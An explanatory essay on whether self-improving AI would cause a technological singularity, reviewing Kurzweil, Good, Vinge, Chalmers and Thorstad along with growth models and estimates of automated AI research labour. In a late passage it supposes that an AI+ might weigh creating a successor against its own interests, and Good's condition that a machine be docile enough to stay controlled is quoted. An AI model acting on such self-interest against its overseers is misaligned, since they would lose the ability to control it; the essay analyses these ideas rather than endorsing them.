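# The technological singularity: whether machines that improve their own design would cause runaway change

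## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it breaks the continuity of human history. In most versions of the idea, this happens because artificial intelligence (AI) becomes better than people at designing AI, and each generation of machines then builds a more capable one in less time. Mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, but they have used the word "singularity" to mean different things.

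### Kurzweil's definition

The best-known version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He led up to the definition with a thought experiment about a thousand scientists, all far faster and more intelligent than any alive today, who set about making themselves more intelligent still. The definition includes only the rupture, while the idea that self-improving intelligence would cause it comes from the thought experiment. A new technology could upend history without any machine improving itself, and machines could also improve themselves for a while with little effect on history.

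Four years later, Kurzweil restated the idea in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He writes that growth rates will remain finite "from a strictly mathematical perspective", but that they will look vertical, and history will look broken, to "unenhanced biological humanity". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he says more bluntly that he uses the word as a metaphor for a shift that people cannot comprehend with their present intelligence.

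Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, first through microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels and, in the 2024 book, through links between the brain's outer layer and computers in the cloud. People who had merged would think fast enough to follow events, so they would experience no break. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for the magazine The Futurist, he also predicts the end of illness, hunger and pollution. Someone could accept that AI progress will accelerate without accepting any of these predictions.

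The merger changes the claim by making the rupture depend on the observer. Kurzweil gives no growth rate or measure of technology above which the singularity has begun, so the claim is hard to test as it stands. The steps of the argument leading up to it are much easier to test.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

The earliest source usually cited for the singularity is Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* recalls a conversation between them about how technology kept advancing faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people's lives could not go on in their familiar form. This wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though Kurzweil later printed it as von Neumann's own words. It does not mention intelligent machines, and the mathematician and science-fiction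 writer Vernor Vinge (1993) remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the sentence, but Kurzweil drops it. Good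 thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

Much of this argument rests on Good's definition of the machine as one that beats people at everything, including machine design. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the next step. If people designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than they are, then it can design something beyond their reach, and so something more intelligent than itself. The same goes for its successor. But the reasoning doesn't establish how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never reaches 20.

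Writing for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he emphasized that nobody can foresee what would follow. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people run simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and that we would be as poorly able to predict their actions as animals are to predict ours. He saw four routes to such minds: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

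Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Computer hardware would stop improving at its usual rate in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Machines would be very powerful, but they would not cause runaway change. He thought this world would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

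### Three meanings of one word

By 2007 the word was carrying too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and found that the main ones fell into much the same groups:

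- Accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associates with Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps getting faster. In its strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
- A limit to prediction, or "event horizon", associated with Vinge. Minds greater than ours will make the future far stranger than we expect. In its strong form, nobody can predict anything beyond that point.
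- An intelligence explosion, associated with Good. Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop. In its strong form, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits intervene.

Yudkowsky observed that the modest forms support one another, while the strong forms contradict one another. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, involves forecasting what a superior mind will do, which the strong event-horizon view rules out. The forecast also assumes that the trend will continue once the designers are no longer human, contrary to the strong explosion view.

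So evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to another. Falling computer prices support the claim of accelerating change, but people could have achieved them without self-improving machines. Writers also use the labels differently. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion itself, whether or not anything goes to infinity. It is clearer to use "singularity" in Kurzweil's sense, for the break in history, and "intelligence explosion" for its proposed cause, an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that squeezes years of advances into months or less.

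### Kinds of growth

Whether progress runs away depends on the kind of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period, so its percentage rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises. Singular growth is the extreme case, in which the quantity in a mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. Here is an invented quantity that starts at 1 and grows in each of the four ways.

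| Year | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Super-exponential (×2, then ×3, ×4 …) | Singular (6 ÷ years left until year 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | no finite value |

The singular column is the slowest for most of the table. It catches up with the linear column only in year 5, then passes 5,040 about ten hours before the end of year 6. Its percentage growth reveals the pattern much earlier, rising from 20% in the first year to 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100%. A rising growth rate is therefore a better sign of a runaway than the current size of the quantity.

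Chalmers quotes an example of singular growth that Yudkowsky gave in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so an infinite number of doublings would happen within four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought and requires nothing else. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite growth, but replies that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could go far beyond us before it stopped.

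Kurzweil describes "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Such growth is faster than exponential but still finite at every date, so it is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg regrets that the word "singularity" has led people to assume a mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. That objection does not apply to Kurzweil's claim.

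A better objection is that an exponential curve has no "knee", Kurzweil's term for the place where exponential growth becomes noticeable. The apparent bend moves with the chart's scale. In *The Six Epochs*, he tells of a lake owner who goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings later they have covered the lake and killed the fish. The pads kept doubling at the same rate throughout, and the owner was shocked because the lake is finite.

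Plain exponential growth causes a rupture only when it crosses some threshold outside itself, and even linear growth can do that. Sandberg sketches a case in which machine intelligence rises steadily from far below ours, attracts little notice, and then crosses the fairly narrow range of human ability in what feels like a jump. Kurzweil needs something stronger, a threshold that changes the growth once machines cross it. He argues that machines will cross it when they can do engineering as people do, because they will then be able to rewrite their own programs, and the cycle of redesign will keep getting faster.

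Growth can also slow as it nears a ceiling, as in a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, so anything that needs matter must eventually grow more slowly than an exponential. Knowledge has less obvious limits, although a finite stock of useful facts would produce the same flattening. Self-improving AI might therefore accelerate without any limit that matters to us, make a huge leap and level off, or stall early, and its initial growth could look much the same in all three cases.

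### The argument as a chain

The route from present-day AI to a singularity runs through four claims.

1. **AI reaches human skill at designing AI.** The work in question is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all of it at least as well and as cheaply as people. Controlled tests of AI systems on research tasks bear on this directly, and so do the records of companies that use AI in their own laboratories.
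2. **Better AI designs better AI faster.** Saving researchers' time is not enough if something else was holding them up. The relevant evidence is uplift, meaning the factor by which AI assistance raises research output, together with the time that passes between one generation of AI systems and the next.
3. **The gains compound rather than fade.** Each improvement has to make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems have got harder. Past research records show how quickly ideas become expensive to find, and mathematical models work out what follows from a given rate. Long historical trends show whether growth has ever sped up in this way. Thought experiments and philosophical arguments can expose the assumptions, but they cannot measure the rates.
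4. **The result transforms society.** Here the evidence lies outside the laboratory, in how quickly earlier technologies spread and what AI is doing to science, work and economic output.

Expert forecasts cover the whole chain of claims, though they mostly restate other evidence. Each claim can be true even if the next is false. An AI system that doubled the output of every AI researcher would be strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it would not show that the speed-up feeds itself, and still less that the rest of the world must change at the same pace. People on both sides of the dispute conflate these claims. Even people who are able to build better machines might not build them. Chalmers allows for this by adding the proviso "absent defeaters" to his own version of the argument. The defeaters he means are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

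### Compute, efficiency and bottlenecks

Whether the gains compound depends on the inputs to AI progress. One input is compute, the computing power developers use to train and run AI systems and to test ideas for improving them. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can match its earlier system with half the compute, or use the same compute to build a better one. Better algorithms are software and can be installed on existing machines at once, while more compute requires designing and manufacturing more chips.

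*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, and the main delay is the time it takes to train a new model. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI helps make more chips, which has the longest delay because it requires building new factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last. An intelligence explosion could run on the software loop alone, or it could also need one or both of the hardware loops, which would make it slower.

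The software loop might stall for lack of compute to run experiments. Compute would then be a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole process however much the others grow. For example, if AI does nine tenths of a project instantly and the last tenth takes as long as before, the project takes a tenth of the time. An AI a million times more intelligent would not speed it up further unless it found a way to shorten the last tenth.

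## The thought experiment of a thousand fast, brilliant scientists

Before defining the singularity, Kurzweil considers the objection that progress should stop accelerating at some point, because people can only think so fast and will fail to keep up with their own inventions. He agrees that this is true of people as they are now. He then asks what a thousand scientists could achieve if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and worked a thousand times faster. He writes that one year would be like a millennium for them.

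The scientists would spend some of this time inventing technology to make themselves more intelligent and changing their own thought processes to think faster still. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's scientists, "an hour would result in a century of progress (in today's terms)". *The Six Epochs* repeats the passage in nearly the same words.

Some quotations of the passage leave out the self-improvement in the middle. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, for instance, uses an ellipsis to join the scientists who are a thousand times faster directly to the century of progress in an hour. The arithmetic then no longer works, because a thousandfold speedup fits only about six weeks of work into an hour. The cut also removes the only part of the passage in which anyone becomes more intelligent.

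Kurzweil doesn't say how long the scientists would take to increase their speed from a thousandfold to a millionfold. If it took a thousand years of thought, they would finish in one calendar year, which makes the story persuasive. But if they also needed new hardware for their brains, building the factories to make it could be a bottleneck. Putting dates on the steps requires a mathematical model, such as Ray Solomonoff's series in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

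### A century of progress in an hour

A year has about 8,766 hours, so a million hours is about 114 years. Speed alone therefore accounts for Kurzweil's century, without counting the millionfold intelligence or the thousand scientists.

The scientists need their extra intelligence because Kurzweil measures their century of progress "in today's terms". A century of progress at today's rate is the work of all the world's researchers, and he has only a thousand. If the world has ten million researchers, they do a billion years of work in a century, while a thousand scientists thinking for 114 years do 114,000. The thousand would have to be nearly nine thousand times as productive per year of work to match them. A millionfold gain in intelligence would be more than enough if output rose in proportion to intelligence. Kurzweil doesn't argue that output would rise this way, and nobody has a scale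 on which one mind is a million times more intelligent than another.

The millionfold speed has a firmer basis, though only as a claim about a mind's components. Kurzweil points out that electronic circuits are several million times faster than the brain's basic operations, and that signals travel at least three million times faster in machines than in nerves. But how fast a machine thinks also depends on how many steps a thought takes, and it may need more steps than a brain does.

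### Number, speed and intelligence

Multiplying Kurzweil's first three figures gives a billion. That product would be meaningful only if having a thousand times as many scientists were worth the same as making them a thousand times faster or a thousand times more intelligent.

A thousand people working for a year put in as many hours as one person working for a thousand years. But the one person can build each result on the last, while the thousand all start with the same knowledge, and some of them will duplicate each other's work. Economists often represent this loss by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. If output grows with the square root of headcount, a thousand people count as about 32. A contributor to the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a blog post by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, said 0.4 was about the lowest power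 they had heard of, which would make a thousand people count as about 16.

Speed avoids this loss, because a faster thinker can still build on earlier results. But thinking faster doesn't speed up the rest of the world. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. To scientists who think a thousand times faster than we do, three months would feel like 250 years. At a millionfold speed, a measurement that takes one second would feel like eleven and a half days. Kurzweil's scientists can do a century of thinking in an hour, but they still have only an hour to run experiments. That might be plenty for a mathematician, but it would be of little use to someone testing whether a drug is safe over five years.

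Higher intelligence could reduce the waiting, since better researchers choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. In their modelling, however, they assume that gains in capability are worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call a "potentially questionable" assumption.

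*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, AI researchers can become more efficient, so that the same compute runs more of them, or more capable, so that they can do a larger share of the research. If only efficiency improves, their number grows rapidly, but growth slows because the people doing the remaining tasks can't keep up. If only capability improves, their number stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find, so exponential growth can't be sustained. A lasting acceleration therefore requires both improvements.

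### A country of geniuses

The best-known modern version of the thought experiment comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which *Counting AGIs* quotes, he argues that the computers used to train a powerful AI model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei imagines thousands of times more researchers than Kurzweil does, but they are much slower than even Kurzweil's first scientists.

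Amodei also expects much less from them. According to *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, he was 90% confident in February 2026 that such AI would arrive within ten years, and he thinks it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That would make progress in biology about ten times faster. Since each of his millions of geniuses works at least ten times faster than a person, his forecast implies that the rate of progress would increase far less than the amount of research labour.

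AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, also states the number of copies and their speed separately. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. But if output grows with the square root of headcount, this total isn't enough to compare the two workforces, because the million fast copies count as 50,000 researchers and the 50 million slow ones as about 7,000.

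### Counting the AI workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers one AI developer could run. They calculate that OpenAI's compute for running models could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that language models read and write. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the estimate treats 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens per working day, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

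The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2025. Epoch AI measured a day's work in two ways, by the speed of human thought (about 380 words a minute) and by the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour.

| Estimate | Tokens generated per day | Tokens per working day | Workers |
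|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, human thinking speed | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues, AI research tasks | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |

Epoch AI combined its two methods into a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. It also divided the available compute by a common estimate of the brain's computing power, which gave only about 100,000 workers.

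These figures don't mean that OpenAI already has millions of researchers. Epoch AI counts workers only on tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues assume that AI systems reach expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's systems do. If such a system needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a developer can't use its training computers to run millions of AI researchers and train the next model at the same time. The estimate by Chan and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it counts only the compute for running models. But much of that compute serves customers, and the AI researchers would need additional compute for their experiments.

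Still, Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and not all of them are researchers. Even 2 million automated researchers would be 200 times as many. Under the square-root rule, they would equal about 14 times the present research effort, and 200 million would equal about 141 times. The number of automated researchers could also keep rising without new computers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

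### How many researchers can work at once

Under the square-root rule, each extra researcher adds less than the one before but always adds something. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 41%, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from a billion to two billion. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. Trammell points out that standard growth models let technology advance as fast as you like if you hire enough researchers.

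His example is a team trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

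Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", which includes anything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. At any moment, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology. Suppose an AI company has 20 million AI researchers but its tools can keep only 100,000 of them usefully busy. The rest add nothing until the tools improve, and improving them is itself a research problem.

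AI research has two limits of this kind. Many computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones to finish, so more computers allow more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each experiment shorter. A company also couldn't try every possible model at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1. Storing all the possible versions would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

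The other limit is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans and learn from one another's results. AI systems have a big advantage in this because new copies can start with everything the old ones know, without years of education, and can share code and records. Trammell expects this to produce a large jump when machines take over from people. But the jump would happen only once, and copies tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

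Growth after the jump depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard models are right. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automating R&D will probably cause a technological explosion, but he objects to predicting it, and especially its timing, from past growth rates alone.

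In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord considers it very unlikely that the time between one AI system and its improved successor could shrink arbitrarily close to zero.

### The thought experiment in reverse

It is easier to imagine the effect of losing most of today's AI researchers than the effect of adding millions more. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. If so, adding researchers should speed up progress considerably.

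Greenblatt and Lifland develop the same argument by imagining a company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's AI companies, but the same total amount of compute. The less progress in algorithms someone expects this company to make compared with today's companies, the more they should expect from a company with a huge, fast AI workforce. Someone who thinks the slow company would do nearly as well therefore has a reason to expect little from automation.

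The argument is good evidence that research labour limits AI progress today, but weaker evidence about how much more labour would help. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments. If the researchers think ten times more slowly, the project takes five and a half years, so progress is 5.5 times slower. If they think ten times faster, it takes about six and a half months, so progress is only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinkers would only double the speed, because the experiments would still take six months. Today's companies have also organised their computers and working habits around their present staff. A sudden loss of researchers would disrupt these arrangements, and the damage from that disruption is not evidence about the benefits of adding more researchers.

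Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that a shortage of compute would limit the gains so sharply. They point out that AI researchers now use over ten million times more compute than they did at the time of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from the early 2010s. The field kept advancing across that whole range, so they see little reason to think that labour and compute must stay close to a fixed ratio. A reader of the post replied that the scarce input might be experiments on models close to the size of the largest ones. The number of those experiments did not grow with total compute, because the largest models grew too. If the reader is right, we can't infer from the history since AlexNet what would happen if labour grew and compute stayed fixed.

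### From research labour to progress

Thought experiments of this kind can show that research labour could grow enormously. Once AI systems can do a researcher's job at an affordable price, a developer can copy them, and the estimates of how many copies its computers could run are all far higher than the number of people now doing the work. But Kurzweil's passage also assumes that progress grows with labour, and estimates of the number of copies can't establish that.

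*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this assumption when it puts a rapidly growing AI workforce into a standard model of economic growth. After ten years, technology in the model is about 50 times more productive, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the present pace. But the paper also says that returns could fall if the growing workforce first took on the research that is easiest to divide, leaving each new group of researchers with work that is harder to share. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

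Adding research labour also speeds up progress more in some fields than in others. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in areas from cancer treatment to software design. He finds that the gains from AI depend on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

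For AI research, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that size changes.

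## Philosophical arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil's thousand scientists illustrate how much work fast and brilliant minds might do. Good made a stronger claim, that such minds would start a self-reinforcing process. He argued in a single step that because an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have since debated what it would take to justify that step.

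### The gap in Good's argument

A machine that can design a better one might never do so, or might lack the chips and electricity to run what it has designed. The improvements might also shrink. If the first added 10 points of intelligence, the second 5 and the third 2.5, and the gains kept halving, the total gain would never reach 20.

But whether that sequence counts as a failure depends on the scale. If we score each machine by dividing 20 by the number of points that still separate it from the limit, the scores run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is exponential growth. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) makes a similar point about chess. A program that improves steadily until it plays perfectly goes to infinity on a suitably stretched scale, but Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion. So talk of an explosion means little until someone names a quantity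 that matters in its own right, such as the rate of scientific discovery.

Chalmers heard a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects one. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains have limits that no teacher can remove.

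The parody about teaching has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't prove that an intelligence explosion would happen. If machine design differs from teaching, the difference has to come from facts about machines. The parody shows a gap in Good's proof of an explosion, but it doesn't rule one out.

### Chalmers's three premises

In 2010, Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

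1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". He stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the argument and still expect progress too slow to fit years of advances into months. He does think "within years" is a reasonable reading of the last step, since AI+ would probably run on hardware much faster than a brain.

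To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Observers would exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so our own existence is weak evidence about the odds. In his reply to this and 25 other commentaries, Chalmers rested the premise mainly on brain simulation.

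The second premise requires people to build the first human-level AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating brains more accurately also stops helping beyond a certain point, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

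The third premise contains Good's inference. Chalmers defines a standard step as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If every system creates a successor at least one standard step more intelligent than itself, the chain eventually reaches AI++. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases would converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude steps below the standard size. This reply keeps the inference valid, but the argument then depends on the claim that full-sized steps will continue.

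### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports that claim with a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design will be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. Forty-nine steps of 10% multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

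Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one family of designs, and only long enough to reach AI++. As evidence, he argues that small differences in design ability among people already lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Alan Turing's ability led to a computer, while an average person's led to "nothing of importance."

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) finds two faults with the example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it isn't evidence that returns stay high after dozens of rounds of improvement. Second, it relies on equating intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet far less able to design a computer.

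Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, although they don't refute it. Chalmers suspects that his argument may depend largely on this point, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators discussed it. The thesis is a claim about how much better the next system gets when its designer gets 10% better. A laboratory could try to measure that rate across the generations it has already built, but it would still have to guess whether the rate holds for later ones.

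### Defeaters and other obstacles

Chalmers considers several obstacles to an intelligence explosion, including diminishing returns. We might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or we might be unable to build anything more intelligent than ourselves. He finds both unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution happened to stop close to the maximum.

Some people deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers restates his argument for an intelligence explosion without that assumption. He needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. He worries, however, that the abilities that improve themselves might not be the ones we care about. AI systems might write successors that were better at programming but no better at curing diseases or settling wars. Chalmers replies that a good enough designer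 could build separate systems for those jobs, but he regards the strength of the link between abilities as an open question.

Of the "defeaters" that could prevent an intelligence explosion, Chalmers considers motives, such as a wish to ban the research, more likely than disasters or shortages. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally thought that the United States wouldn't impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) first.

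Machines might have their own motives for stopping self-improvement. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) questions the common assumption that any capable system with a goal will try to improve itself. Chalmers allows that an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its interests. But a single AI+ that greatly valued building successors could be enough to restart the process, especially if it came first and no rival could block it. Motives for stopping could lead someone to choose against an explosion, but they wouldn't show that one was impossible.

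### Thorstad's objections to sustained growth

Thorstad grants that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. This is a strong version of the idea, and he begins by asking for equally strong evidence. That request sets a standard of proof, but it is not evidence about how fast machine intelligence would grow. It also has less force against someone who predicts only a few years of very fast progress.

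His next objection compares research to fishing in a pond. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones left behind are deeper and more cautious. In the same way, each discovery tends to leave harder ones for later, whether the researchers are humans or machines.

Even if improvements in AI become harder to find, machines could greatly increase the amount of research devoted to finding them. Thorstad accepts that his claim is about how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research machines could supply. Suppose each improvement in AI doubles the effective research effort. The next improvement then arrives sooner than the last one did if it is 50% harder to find, but later if it is three times as hard. Settling the matter therefore requires figures from research records for both the difficulty of finding improvements and the growth in research effort.

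Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. His example works like the project whose last tenth AI couldn't shorten, so that the whole project could go at most ten times faster. That limit would prevent unlimited acceleration. But research that went ten times faster would fit five years of progress into six months, which is an intelligence explosion in the more modest sense. How much a bottleneck limits the speedup depends on how much of the work can't be automated.

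Physical limits raise the same issue. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for long. Nobody in this debate disputes that growth must end somewhere, so the important question, as in Chalmers's reply about infinite growth, is how far above human ability the limits lie.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972. He cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

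This is good evidence that more compute alone improves performance less than people often assume. But whether the gains are linear again depends on the scale. Chess and Go players measure their strength in Elo points, and every additional 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to propose a better measure, and they should. It should track the ability to do AI research, because an explosion requires that ability to drive its own improvement.

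Thorstad also criticizes the argument in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom holds that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get singular growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by pointing to decades of steady progress in computing, assuming that the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort behind better chips rose about eighteenfold, so recalcitrance was rising.

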